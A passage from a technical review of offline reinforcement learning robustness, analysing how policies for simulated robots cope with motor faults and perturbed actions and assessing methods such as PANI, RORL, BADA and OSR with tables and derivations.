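| Hopper, medium data | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 | 37% |
| Hopper, online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 | 14% |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 | 6% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert data | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 | 19% |
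| HalfCheetah, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 | 59% |
| HalfCheetah, online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 | 58% |
| Ant, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 | below zero |
| Ant, medium-expert data | 4,323 | 3,483 | 1,459 | 34% |
| Ant, medium data | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 | 43% |
| Ant, online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 | 25% |

These averages are calculated from the scores of the individual algorithms. For Hopper with medium-expert data, the paper prints averages of 1,262 under random perturbations and 700 under attack, which don't match its own rows. An average of 700 would make medium-expert data look better than medium data, but the correct average, 462, lies between the scores for expert and medium data.

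Under random perturbations, the offline HalfCheetah policies trained on expert data outscore the online ones, 7,756 to 5,997, but mainly because they score higher without perturbations. They keep 72% of their undisturbed reward, whereas the online policies keep 83%. Under attack, the offline policies keep 6% and the online policies keep 58%. On Hopper, however, both groups keep about 15%, so an online-trained policy isn't necessarily more robust.

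Ant's score was negative partly because its perturbations were larger. When Ayabe and colleagues limited Ant's perturbations to 30%, the policies trained on expert data averaged 1,689 under attack, or 38% of their undisturbed score.

### Offline training or narrow data?

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the vulnerability primarily to the offline setting itself when they discuss the expert-data comparison, but to the limited diversity of the training data in their conclusion. The second explanation fits the table better. On medium data, the same three offline algorithms keep as much of their HalfCheetah reward as the online ones do, and they outscore the online algorithms under attack on both Hopper and Ant.

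TD3 and TD3+BC are the most similar pair of online and offline algorithms. On HalfCheetah, TD3 keeps 52% of its reward under attack, while TD3+BC keeps 10% when trained on expert data and 62% when trained on medium data. The online average for HalfCheetah is also much higher because of PPO, which keeps 88%. Without PPO, the online algorithms average a reward of 3,277 under attack, almost the same as the offline average of 3,281 with medium data.

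It is less clear that the *coverage* of medium data explains the improvement, because policies trained on these data also run more slowly. A robot running at half the speed may tolerate a weak motor better, whatever data it was trained on. The medium-expert results help to separate the two explanations. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC runs as fast with medium-expert data as with expert data (scoring 11,729 and 11,713), but its score under attack is 2,273 rather than 1,227. So broader data seem to help even at the same speed, though the policy still keeps only 19% of its undisturbed score. With medium data it keeps 62%, but its undisturbed score is half as high.

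The Hopper results also suggest that coverage isn't the whole explanation. Ayabe and colleagues grouped the state-action pairs of each robot's expert and medium data into 100 clusters and checked how evenly each dataset filled them. Medium data were more evenly spread for HalfCheetah and Ant, but the two Hopper datasets were about equally even, and Hopper's retained share still rose from 15% to 37%. Evenness is a crude measure of coverage, since a dataset can be evenly spread over the clusters and still lack the actions that would prevent a fall.

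Attacking the expert that produced the data would be a more direct test, because that policy learned online and runs at the same speed as its imitators. If it proved just as fragile, offline training would not explain the fragility. Ayabe and colleagues report no such test. Their standard deviations measure variation between test episodes rather than between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

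### Why training on perturbed actions failed

Online methods often become robust by training under disturbances, so Ayabe and colleagues tried an offline equivalent. They multiplied every action in the expert data by $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ was either random or an adversarial perturbation they had found for each algorithm, and retrained the policies. Random perturbations made little difference for most algorithms, but adversarial ones led to much lower scores. On HalfCheetah, the average undisturbed score fell from 10,814 to 857, and the score under attack fell from 595 to 21.

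Ayabe and colleagues did not re-simulate the perturbed actions, so each record kept the reward and next state that the original action had produced. They say that the policy therefore couldn't evaluate the perturbed actions or learn corrective ones. A little algebra shows that training on the new labels teaches the policy to correct in the wrong direction, which is a worse problem than missing information.

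Let $g = 1+\delta$ be the fraction of each command that the motor delivers. The log shows that executing $a$ leads to $s'$. To reach $s'$ with the faulty motor, the policy must command $c$ such that $gc = a$, so

$$c = \frac{a}{g}.$$

For a motor at 70%, the command must be 1.43 times the original action. The perturbed dataset instead pairs $s'$ with a command of $ga$, or 0.7 times the original. A policy that imitates this label on the faulty machine executes $g^2a$, or 0.49 times the original. For a recorded torque of 0.6, the alternatives are as follows:

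| Label in the dataset | Command after imitation | Torque from a motor at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Original action | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Original action × 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Original action ÷ 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The critic learns the same mistake because its training data pair a torque of 0.42 with the reward and next state that result from 0.6. These records would be correct for a machine whose motor delivers 143% of its command, so the dataset trains the policy for the opposite fault.

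This explanation fits the odd result that, on all three robots, the policies trained on adversarially perturbed data scored higher on average under random perturbations than under none (1,805 versus 857 on HalfCheetah). A policy that has learned to command only 0.7 times the right torque does badly on an unperturbed robot, but a random perturbation that strengthens the motor by 30% raises the executed torque to 0.91 times the right value.

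The algebra also suggests why random perturbations did little harm to TD3+BC, which trains its policy with a squared-error penalty. Since $\delta$ averages zero, the perturbed labels average to the original action, and a policy trained with such a penalty learns roughly that average. TD3+BC's score on undisturbed HalfCheetah fell only from 11,713 to 11,334. IQL's score fell from 9,316 to 3,618, which this argument doesn't explain.

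Relabelling a log can still be useful despite the experiment's result. If the designer knows the fault and it stays fixed, dividing the recorded actions by $g$ gives correct data for the faulty machine without new simulation. The rewards also remain correct if they depend on the executed torque, as they do in these tasks.

### When no single command is right

The correction is harder when the policy doesn't know which fault it faces. Suppose the right torque in some state is $x$, and the motor may deliver either 70% or 130% of its command. The policy would need to command $1.43x$ in the first case and $0.77x$ in the second. A memoryless policy, which sees only the current state, has to use the same command $c$ in both. Its worst error is

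$$\max\big(|0.7c - x|,\ |1.3c - x|\big),$$

which is smallest at $c = x$, where both errors are 30% of $x$. In other words, the command with the smallest worst-case error is the one that makes no correction at all.

Relabelling for both faults makes things worse. If each record appears once for each fault, with the correct commands $1.43x$ and $0.77x$, squared-error imitation learns their average, $1.10x$. The stronger motor then executes $1.43x$ instead of $x$, an error of 43%.

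A memoryless policy can still be robust in other ways. It can choose a gait in which a 30% error does little harm, even if that gait is slower. It can also react to the error's effects. If a weak knee leaves the robot lower than usual, the policy can observe this in the next state and command more torque. But a log of undisturbed expert walking may contain neither that gait nor the low posture. A policy with memory could also estimate the error by comparing its recent commands with the motion that followed. If the robot repeatedly accelerates by 70% of the expected amount, the motor is probably weak, and the policy can divide its next command by 0.7.

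Even knowing the fault exactly is sometimes not enough to reproduce the recorded actions, because of the torque limits described in the first section. If commands are capped at 1, a motor at 70% can reproduce recorded torques only up to 0.7. For Ant, with perturbations of up to 50%, the limit can be as low as 0.5. An expert that runs fast by using full torque will have many recorded actions above these limits, and relabelling cannot make them reproducible.

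### Do the constraints prevent compensation?

In their 2025 paper on fine-tuning, Ayabe and colleagues argue that the restrictions in offline methods are themselves an obstacle. Their Lemma 1 concerns methods that keep the policy $\pi$ within a distance $\rho$ of the behaviour policy $\beta$:

$$D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big) \le \rho.$$

According to the lemma, if good performance under disturbance requires intended actions outside this neighbourhood in some states, such a method "cannot generally be expected" to learn the compensation from the dataset alone. The proof sketch gives two reasons. The log contains only undisturbed transitions, so it provides no training signal about disturbed outcomes. Even with that signal, the constraint would block the necessary change.

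The point about the constraint is true almost by definition, since a method that must stay inside a region can't learn an action outside it. It applies directly to BCQ with the settings above. If the expert always used a torque of 0.6, a motor at 70% strength requires a command of 0.86 to match it, but BCQ can't go far beyond 0.65. TD3+BC has no such hard limit, and in the earlier example its policy moved to 0.85 because the critic's slope was steep enough. But there is no reason to expect a critic trained on a healthy robot to slope towards 0.86, because 0.6 was the right torque for that robot.

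The claim that the log provides no signal is too strong. If the designer divides the recorded actions by 0.7 before training, the correct command lies in the middle of the relabelled data, and BCQ can learn it without loosening its constraint. The conflict arises because these methods compare the intended action with the log, when the executed action should resemble the logged ones. Relabelling requires a known fault, however, and the policies in the experiments faced unknown ones.

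As mentioned in the third section, the lemma has an exception for datasets that already cover the necessary compensating actions. Ayabe and colleagues argue that such coverage is unlikely with adversarial perturbations, because compensation then tends to require actions that are rare in the dataset. Coverage alone also isn't enough, because the training objective has to include the fault. If a dataset contains every torque from 0.4 to 0.9, BCQ can command 0.86, but it will still select 0.6 if that torque has the highest value on a healthy robot.

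Their experiments allow a rough test of how much the constraint matters. They trained TD3+BC on expert data, then trained the policy in the simulator for a million more steps without the cloning penalty. The next table shows scores under attack for policies whose simulator training was *without* any disturbance. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Robot | After offline training | After undisturbed practice |
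|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 | 41.0 |
| Ant | −21.0 | 32.9 |

On HalfCheetah and Ant, the policies became much more robust even though they had never encountered a faulty motor. On HalfCheetah, the undisturbed score fell only from 96.6 to 92.7, so a much slower gait doesn't explain the gain. These results are consistent with the offline constraint having made the policies fragile, but practice also supplied new data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

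In another test, they had the policy practise under adversarial perturbations, with and without the cloning penalty. Robustness improved further in both cases. Keeping the penalty slowed learning but lowered the final scores only slightly, which suggests that the lack of data on disturbances matters more than the penalty.

This test probably understates the constraint's effect in offline training. During practice, the penalty presumably pulled the policy towards the actions in its replay buffer, the store of experience used for training. That buffer started with none of the offline data for Hopper and a small share of it for the other robots. As the policy learned to compensate, its new actions entered the buffer, and the penalty's target moved with them. In offline training, the target stays at the expert's original actions.

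### Robust offline methods in a wider comparison

Unlike the offline methods in these experiments, the eight in *RobustRLlib* were designed for robustness, though none of them targets action perturbations. Chen and colleagues tested them under 110 altered conditions on six tasks. By the definition used here, 42 of these conditions involve action perturbations: 32 change motor strength, 6 change the engine power of a simulated lander, and 4 change the command.

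Five of the eight methods build on IQL, so Chen and colleagues could compare each of them with plain IQL. The gains are in points on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, averaged over all the altered conditions:

| Type of method | Methods compared | Gain over base algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, adversary disturbs the state readings | 1 | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, rewrites the data to weaken spurious correlations | 1 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
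| Offline, trains on futures from a learned model | 3 | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |
| Online, changes the learning objective | 3 | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Online, trains in disturbed simulators | 2 | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |

Only one of the offline intervals excludes zero. The three methods that use a learned model score 9.8 points above the average of all six standard algorithms in the library, but only 2.5 points above IQL. Most of their apparent advantage therefore comes from IQL, which has no special protection against disturbances.

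Chen and colleagues suggest that the offline gains are small because fixed datasets cover few of the tested disturbances and because conservative updates may limit what the methods can learn. Their comparison can't separate these causes, since the offline methods share both limitations. The averages also combine motor faults with changes in gravity, body shape, friction and wind, so a method's gain on motor faults could be larger than its overall gain.

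A separate set of tests on Hopper examines each source of disturbance on its own. Its five action tests add uniform noise of up to 0.10 to each command, add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, shift every motor by 0.05, or push against the chosen action by 0.10 or 0.20. These disturbances differ from the faults Ayabe and colleagues simulated. Random noise changes at every step and partly averages out, whereas the error from a worn motor keeps the same direction throughout an episode. A fixed error of 0.10 is also large for a torque of 0.2 but small for a torque near 1, where a 30% fault changes the action by 0.3.

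Across the different sources of disturbance, most offline robust methods performed similarly to their base algorithms, and no offline method was always best. The type of disturbance a method was designed for was also a poor predictor of which types it handled well. An online method designed to withstand errors in the state readings performed best in the action tests.

Delays, which make the robot execute an earlier command in place of the current one, are also action perturbations, and they were especially harmful. Chen and colleagues tested RORL, their strongest robust offline method, and their strongest online method on Hopper with delays of one or two control steps (8 or 16 milliseconds). The delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late tends to fall.

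## Can smoothing or added noise fill in the missing actions?

Suppose a log contains a knee torque of 0.6 in some state, but not the 0.42 that a motor at 70% strength would deliver. An offline learner can guess that the two torques have similar results. Several methods build this guess into training by spreading recorded information to nearby actions or states. The guess is sound only where the true Q-function changes slowly.

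### How much a small disturbance can cost

Suppose the designer knows a number $L$ such that, in every state the robot can reach and for any two actions,

$$|Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a')| \le L\,\|a-a'\|.$$

A disturbance that moves one executed action by a distance $d$ then reduces the expected return by at most $Ld$. With $L = 5$, lowering the action from 0.6 to 0.42 reduces it by at most $5 \times 0.18 = 0.9$. If a disturbance of this size recurs at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most $Ld/(1-\gamma)$, which is a hundred times the single-step bound when $\gamma = 0.99$.

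The bound is most useful for small disturbances. In an NR-MDP with $\alpha = 0.1$ and torques between −1 and 1, a motor's executed torque differs from the intended torque by at most 0.2, while a PR-MDP adversary can change it by up to 2.

Where the bound holds with a small $L$, it can limit how bad a missing action could be. In the third section's five-action illustration, recorded actions 0 to 3 had rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, and the log lacked action 4. If $L$ is below 0.4, action 4 is worth more than 0.6, and intending action 3 has the best worst case. But the jump from 0.7 to 1.0 shows only that $L$ is at least 0.3, and nothing in the log sets an upper limit. In the world where action 4 breaks the machine, $L$ is 6.

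Contact and falling can produce such cliffs on a real robot. Suppose a torque of 0.60 swings the foot clear of the ground and has a value of 10, while at 0.55 the toe catches, the robot falls and the value is 0. Then $L$ is at least $10/0.05 = 200$, and the bound on the loss from a 0.18 drop in torque is 36, although at most 10 can be lost. If the log contains only torques from 0.6 to 0.8, with values between 9 and 10, a designer would estimate $L$ at about 5 and expect the same drop to lose at most 0.9.

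Even without a sudden contact, small differences can grow. Suppose the reward changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of change in the state, and the gap between two nearby trajectories grows by at most a factor $K$ per step under the policy. The slope of the state value is then at most

$$\ell\,(1 + \gamma K + \gamma^2K^2 + \dots) = \frac{\ell}{1-\gamma K},$$

provided $\gamma K < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $9.2\,\ell$ for $K = 0.9$ and $100\,\ell$ for $K = 1$. For $K = 1.02$ the sum diverges, so the argument gives no bound at all. Smoothness is therefore a reasonable assumption for a robot that recovers from small disturbances by itself, and a poor one for a robot that is close to falling.

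### Training on noisy actions

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*, spread recorded outcomes across the whole action range. Their method, PANI, changes only how the critic learns:

1. Draw a recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$.
2. Draw a noisy action $a'$ from a distribution $q_\sigma(\cdot\mid a)$ centred on the recorded action, such as a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
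3. Compute the usual target $y$ from the recorded reward and next state, and subtract the squared distance between the two actions:
$$\bar y = y - \|a-a'\|^2.$$
4. Move the critic's estimate for $(s,a')$ towards $\bar y$.

If the usual target for a torque of 0.6 is 11, PANI lowers the target to 10.99 for a noisy torque of 0.5, 10.97 for 0.42 and 10 for −0.4. The robot never executed the noisy torques, so these targets combine a real outcome with an artificial penalty. The perturbed datasets of Ayabe and colleagues, described in the previous section, also attached original outcomes to altered actions. PANI avoids the worst consequence of this mismatch because it lowers the value of the altered actions and does not train the policy to imitate them.

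Oh and Lee prove that a critic trained to the minimum of this loss is the exact Q-function of a different decision process, the *noisy action MDP*. In that process, the result of an action $a'$ is a weighted average of the results of recorded actions. The weight of a recorded action $a$ is the probability that $a'$ came from it:

$$w(a\mid s,a') = \frac{\beta(a\mid s)\,q_\sigma(a'\mid a)}{\sum_b \beta(b\mid s)\,q_\sigma(a'\mid b)},$$

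where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The transition probabilities and rewards are then

$$P_\sigma(s'\mid s,a') = \sum_a w(a\mid s,a')\,P(s'\mid s,a), \qquad R_\sigma(s,a') = \sum_a w(a\mid s,a')\big(r(s,a)-\|a-a'\|^2\big).$$

In a simple one-step example, the log contains two equally common actions, −1 with a reward of 0 and 1 with a reward of 1. Normal noise is added to each action, and the square of the noise is subtracted from its reward. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a noisy action of 0.5 came from the recorded action 1 with probability 0.98, so its expected reward is $0.98 \times 0.75 - 0.02 \times 2.25 \approx 0.70$. With $\sigma = 1$, the probability falls to 0.73 and the expected reward to about −0.06, because wider noise gives more weight to the distant action −1.

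In the noisy action MDP, the robot executes exactly the action it intends, so despite the name, the noise does not represent noisy motors. Instead, the model assigns each unrecorded action the results of its recorded neighbours. This differs from the NR-MDP, where a disturbance changes which action the robot executes and the true physics then determines the result.

### What the theorem on unfamiliar actions guarantees

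For finite sets of states and actions, Oh and Lee prove that the optimal policy of the noisy action MDP stays close to the data when the noise is small enough. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a noise level $\sigma'$ such that, whenever $0 < \sigma < \sigma'$, every action the policy chooses is within squared distance $\varepsilon$ of an action recorded in the same state.

The proof starts from the limit of vanishing noise, where all the weight goes to the nearest recorded action. If that action is $a$, then

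$$Q(s,a') = Q(s,a) - \|a-a'\|^2.$$

An unrecorded action therefore always has a lower value than its nearest recorded neighbour, so an optimal policy never selects it. The rest of the proof shows that values change only slightly when the noise is small but nonzero.

The theorem concerns intended actions. Under it, the policy does not choose a torque of 0.42 when the log contains only 0.6, but a weak motor can still produce 0.42 when the policy intends 0.6. The critic then assigns 0.42 almost the same value as 0.6, even if the lower torque makes the robot fall.

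Adding an adversary to such a critic would not reveal the danger. In the five-action illustration, the limiting value of action 4 is $1.0 - 1^2 = 0$, so the worst case of intending 3 is 0 and the learner would choose 2. If the designer measured the same actions in units four times as large, neighbouring actions would be 0.25 apart, the limiting value of action 4 would be 0.94, and the learner would choose 3. The choice depends on the units of the action rather than on evidence about action 4.

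Oh and Lee also bound the difference between a policy's returns in the real process and the noisy one. The bound multiplies the average mismatch in transition probabilities by the largest reward and by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 20,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$. An average mismatch of 0.1% therefore allows the returns to differ by about 20 times the largest reward. The bound shows that the two processes agree when the noise is small and the policy stays near the data, but it guarantees little about disturbed actions.

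### Benchmark results without disturbed actions

Oh and Lee added PANI to TD3 and IQL to create TD3-AN and IQL-AN. On 18 D4RL datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, TD3-AN averaged 82.1, compared with 70.3 for TD3+BC, and IQL-AN averaged 79.6, compared with 72.9 for IQL. TD3-AN needed no behaviour-cloning penalty on these tasks, so the penalised critic was enough to keep the policy near the data. ReBRAC, a tuned method that penalises departures from recorded actions, scored 81.2, so TD3-AN's advantage over the best simple alternative was small.

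These averages use the best noise level for each dataset. To generate each noisy action, the algorithm draws $t$ log-uniformly between $\sigma$ and 1, then picks a uniformly random action with probability $t$ and otherwise adds normal noise with standard deviation $t$. About 63% of the noisy actions are uniformly random at $\log\sigma = -1$, and 5% are at $\log\sigma = -20$. On expert Hopper data, TD3-AN scored 109 with the first setting and 37 with the second. On HalfCheetah data from a complete training run, it scored −1 with the first and 81 with the second.

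With a single setting for all 18 datasets, TD3-AN averaged at most 76.2 and IQL-AN 64.7, which is lower than plain IQL's average. Oh and Lee acknowledge that choosing the noise level is hard without access to the environment. They suggest wide noise for logs with little action variety and narrow noise for diverse logs.

They also measured how often the critic rated a uniformly random action above the recorded one. The rate fell from 48% with TD3+BC to 3% with TD3-AN on expert Hopper data, and from 11% to 0.4% on medium HalfCheetah data. PANI removes high estimates for unfamiliar actions, but the measurement doesn't show whether the lower estimates are correct, because the training loss lowers them regardless of the physics.

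Oh and Lee added noise only when training the critic, and all their scores come from robots that execute the intended action exactly. One part of TD3-AN resembles execution noise, because TD3 adds a small random jitter (standard deviation 0.2 per motor in the settings used here) to the next action when it computes a target. The target therefore includes random variation in the robot's next action. But the critic values the jittered actions mainly from penalised copies of recorded outcomes, so it rates a jitter that would cause a fall about the same as any other of the same size.

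### Smoothing around recorded states

*RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) spreads information to nearby *states* instead of adding noise to actions. The researchers wanted a policy to withstand wrong sensor readings, and found that the values CQL learns can change sharply between neighbouring states. RORL starts from SAC-N with ten critics and adds three terms to its training. Each term uses perturbed states $\hat s$ in which every reading differs from a recorded state $s$ by at most $\epsilon$.

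The first term smooths the critic. For a recorded action $a$, let $\delta = Q(\hat s,a) - Q(s,a)$. The algorithm samples 10 or 20 perturbed states, picks the one with the largest loss and trains the critic to reduce

$$(1-\tau)\max(\delta,0)^2 + \tau\min(\delta,0)^2.$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, the loss is 0.8 when a perturbed state's value is 1 too high and 0.2 when it is 1 too low, so RORL penalizes overestimates more heavily.

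The second term adds pessimism at the perturbed states. The algorithm draws an action $\hat a$ from the current policy at $\hat s$ and sets the target to $Q(\hat s,\hat a) - \lambda u(\hat s,\hat a)$, where $u$ is the standard deviation across the ten critics and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. Earlier ensemble methods penalised unfamiliar actions only at recorded states.

The third term smooths the policy, by penalising the largest difference it finds between the policy's action distributions at $s$ and at $\hat s$.

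Yang and colleagues then attacked the sensor readings of finished policies trained on medium data. One attack changed the readings at random, two changed them to alter the policy's action as much as possible, and two changed them to make the policy choose the action with the lowest Q-value. The largest attacks shifted each reading by 0.3 of its standard deviation. The table gives each method's average D4RL score over all five attacks and all strengths. Each method used ten critics.

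| Robot | RORL | EDAC | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.6 | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Walker2d | 71.2 | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| Hopper | 60.7 | 49.9 | 1.0 |

The gain is small on HalfCheetah and over 10 points on the other two robots. SAC-N's score on Hopper is weak evidence about its robustness, because with only ten critics it failed to learn that task even without an attack.

Pessimism contributed more to these results than smoothing did. On Walker2d, the average score of 71.2 fell to 68.7 without critic smoothing, 65.3 without policy smoothing and 45.2 without the pessimistic term. It was 52.4 when Yang and colleagues applied that term only at recorded states. Adding the two smoothing terms to EDAC, without pessimism at perturbed states, made it slightly more robust to the largest attacks but much worse overall. Smoothing can carry a high value from a recorded state into a dangerous neighbouring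 one, so it needs something, such as pessimism at perturbed states, to counteract that.

They also found that an attack's strength depends on the critic that guides it. In the first comparison, the attacker used each policy's own critic. When the attacker used the same critic against both policies on Walker2d, RORL's lead over EDAC under the largest such attack grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points. EDAC's less regular critic had apparently guided the attacker poorly, which made EDAC look more robust than it was. An offline adversary that uses a learned critic to find harmful actions could fail in the same way.

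### Why a weak motor needs a different response

Smoothing is based on the assumption that a small error in the reading should not drastically change the action, as Ayabe and colleagues (2024) point out. RORL's tests fit this assumption because the attacks changed only the readings.

Policy smoothing does not teach a policy to compensate for a weakened motor. If the motor delivers only 70% of each command, the right command rises from 0.6 to 0.86, but the first reading after the fault appears is the same as before. Ayabe and colleagues (2025) add that smoothness penalties, unlike compensation for a fault, are compatible with the offline constraints that keep a policy near its data.

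Smoothing can make the problem worse. Suppose a robot's lean $x$ grows by 20% per step unless its motor corrects it. The policy commands a correction of $-kx$ and the motor delivers a fraction $g$ of it, so the next lean is $(1.2 - gk)\,x$. A smoother policy has a smaller $k$, because its command changes less when the reading changes. The table compares two policies. Its third column gives the standard deviation of the lean when the motor is healthy and each reading has independent sensor noise with a standard deviation of 1.

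| Response $k$ | Lean left after one step, healthy motor | Lean caused by sensor noise | Lean left after one step, motor at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 93% | 0.73 | 101% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 0.87 | 64% |

The smoother policy works better with the noisy sensor. But with the weak motor, the robot's lean under that policy grows by about 1.1% per step and triples in 100 steps, so the robot eventually falls. The robot recovers in both cases under the more responsive policy, because that policy reacts strongly to the posture the weak motor caused.

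A small disturbance may not need such compensation. This may be why an online method designed for sensor errors did best in RobustRLlib's action tests, though RORL performed poorly there when actions were delayed.

Critic smoothing has a different limitation, because the inequality at the start of this section concerns the true Q-function, which training a smooth network does not change. If a torque of 0.55 makes the robot trip, a critic that varies gently between 0.5 and 0.6 misses the sharp drop in value. In addition, RORL smooths across states for a fixed recorded action, so its smoothing term does not compare different torques in the same state.

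### Interpolating between neighbouring transitions

*Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) introduces boundary-aware data augmentation (BADA), which creates new transitions by blending recorded ones. It is designed to replace random blending, which can combine a robot in mid-stride with one that is falling. BADA blends a transition only with a neighbour. The temporal version uses the closer of the previous and next states in the same trajectory, and the spatial version searches the whole dataset for the nearest state.

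The algorithm measures the distance between the two states by their largest difference in any reading. It then draws a blending weight $\eta$ between 0 and that distance, with an upper limit that starts at 0.2 and shrinks during training. If the neighbouring transition is $(\bar s,\bar a,\bar r,\bar s')$, the new one is

$$\big(s+\eta(\bar s-s),\;\; a+\eta(\bar a-a),\;\; r+\eta(\bar r-r),\;\; s'+\eta(\bar s'-s')\big).$$

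Half of each training batch consists of recorded transitions and half of blended ones.

Unlike PANI, BADA changes the next state along with the action. The blended transition would be exact if the physics and the reward were linear between the two neighbours. Gao and colleagues assume only that transition probabilities change at a limited rate with the state and action, and derive an error bound that grows with the distance between the original and blended transitions. That assumption fails at a contact, such as when a robot's foot clears the ground in one transition and catches in its neighbour. The blend then puts the next state partway between a stride and a stumble, although the real robot would do one or the other.

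Some of this was checked directly by setting a simulator to the blended state, executing the blended action and comparing the result with the blended next state and reward. On medium Walker2d data, BADA's errors were smaller than those of random blending, and the spatial version did better than the temporal one. A smaller average error doesn't rule out large errors at the few transitions that involve a contact.

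The main performance tests used only 10% of the data from 12 D4RL datasets. The base algorithm, ANQ, averaged 44.1. Both versions of BADA raised this to about 52, while random blending lowered it to 32. ANQ averaged 70.8 with all the data, so BADA closed a little over a quarter of the gap. A penalised-noise method similar to PANI averaged 44.8, but its noise was fixed at 0.2, and Oh and Lee's results show that performance depends heavily on that setting.

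The robustness tests covered two kinds of error:

- *Wrong sensor readings.* On medium-expert HalfCheetah data, moderate sensor noise reduced TD3+BC from 90.8 to 42.2, and spatial BADA raised the noisy score to 44.6. Under the strongest attack on IQL's readings, it raised the score from 3.8 to 9.0, compared with about 87 without an attack.
- *Corrupted training data.* Gao and colleagues added noise to the next states of 20% of the transitions for three simulated kitchen tasks. CQL's average fell from 26.6 to 19.5, while CQL with either version of BADA fell from about 33.5 to 30.

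Neither kind of test changes the executed action. BADA can also do little to supply the actions that a faulty motor would produce, because every blended action lies between two recorded ones. If the recorded actions are 0.6 and 0.5, the largest weight, 0.2, gives a torque of 0.58, which is far from 0.42.

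## Can a policy learn to return to familiar states after a bad action?

Some methods train the policy to recover when a disturbance occasionally pushes the robot into a state that isn't in the log. If a jerk to the knee leaves a walking robot leaning, the policy's next action should return it to a posture from the log, where the rest of the policy's training applies again. The policy can do this without estimating how harmful the jerk was.

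*Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) lists three ways to reach unfamiliar states: the policy's own unreliable actions, a starting state or random transition outside the data, and changes such as disturbances. Recovery training can help with all three because it starts from the unfamiliar state, however the robot got there. An early version, *Back to the Manifold* (2022), adds a separate recovery policy to a robot trained by imitation. This policy estimates how densely the demonstrations cover each region and moves the robot in the direction of increasing density. The later methods below build recovery into the main policy.

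### Recovery through inverse dynamics

In 2023, Jiang, Yao and Tan, in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR). It relies on an inverse dynamics model, $I(a\mid s,s')$, which predicts the action that leads from one state to a given next state. Training has three parts:

1. For each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, create a copy that starts from a noisy state $\hat s = s+\beta\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\beta$ is small. The copy keeps the recorded action and next state.
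2. Train the inverse model on the originals and the copies to predict $a$ from the starting state and $s'$.
3. Train the policy to choose actions with high Q-values while also reducing the recovery loss
$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb E_{\tilde s,s'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(I(\cdot\mid\tilde s,s')\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)\Big],$$
where $\tilde s$ is an original or noisy state. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

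OSR trains its critic with CQL, so the recovery loss only affects the policy.

Each noisy copy keeps its original action label, which can be wrong for the new starting position. Suppose a joint's next position is its current position plus the action, and the log contains a step from 0 to 0.6 with an action of 0.6. A noisy copy that starts at 0.1 would need an action of 0.5 to reach 0.6, but its label is still 0.6. The copy therefore teaches the model not to correct. The model has to learn the correction from recorded steps that reached similar next positions from different starting points.

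If the starting positions that lead to a given next position are normally distributed with variance $v$, the best model trained on noisy copies makes a fraction $v/(v+\beta^2)$ of the right correction. That fraction is over 99.9% when the standard deviation $\sqrt{v}$ is 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, but it falls to half when $\beta = \sqrt{v}$. If the expert is deterministic, the next position may determine exactly where the step started, in which case $v$ is zero and the model learns no correction.

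OSR needs very small noise. On medium-expert data, Jiang and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the score from 112.9 to 17.1 on Hopper and from 94.6 to 82.3 on HalfCheetah. The wrong labels are one possible reason.

### What the alignment theorem establishes

Jiang and colleagues' main theorem concerns a noisy state $\hat s$ near a recorded state $s$. It states that matching the policy to the inverse model's average prediction gives the same policy as solving

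$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(P(s'\mid s,\beta_{\text{log}})\,\Big\|\,P(s'\mid\hat s,\pi)\Big),$$

where $\beta_{\text{log}}$ is the behaviour policy. In other words, the robot at $\hat s$ should end up with the same distribution over next states as the log shows from $s$. The theorem assumes that the behaviour policy's transitions change gradually with the state, that every next state has some probability from every state, and that the new policy gives every action some minimum probability.

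The two problems agree when the physics is deterministic and only one action leads to each next state, but they can differ when the physics is noisy. Suppose that from $\hat s$, action A leads to state X 80% of the time and to Y otherwise, while action B does the reverse. The behaviour policy would choose each action half the time at $\hat s$, and from $s$ it reaches X 60% of the time. Averaged over the next states reached from $s$, the inverse model predicts A with probability $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2 = 0.56$. Choosing A with that probability leads to X only 53.6% of the time. To reach X 60% of the time, the policy would have to choose A with probability 0.67. The proof bounds one objective by the other, which isn't enough to show that both have the same minimum. So the theorem is best read as an approximation whose error shrinks as $\hat s$ approaches $s$.

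*CDSA* (2024) also uses an inverse model, but it chooses the destination by estimating the direction in which the data become denser. It then computes an auxiliary action that moves the robot in that direction.

### SCAS: familiar and valuable next states

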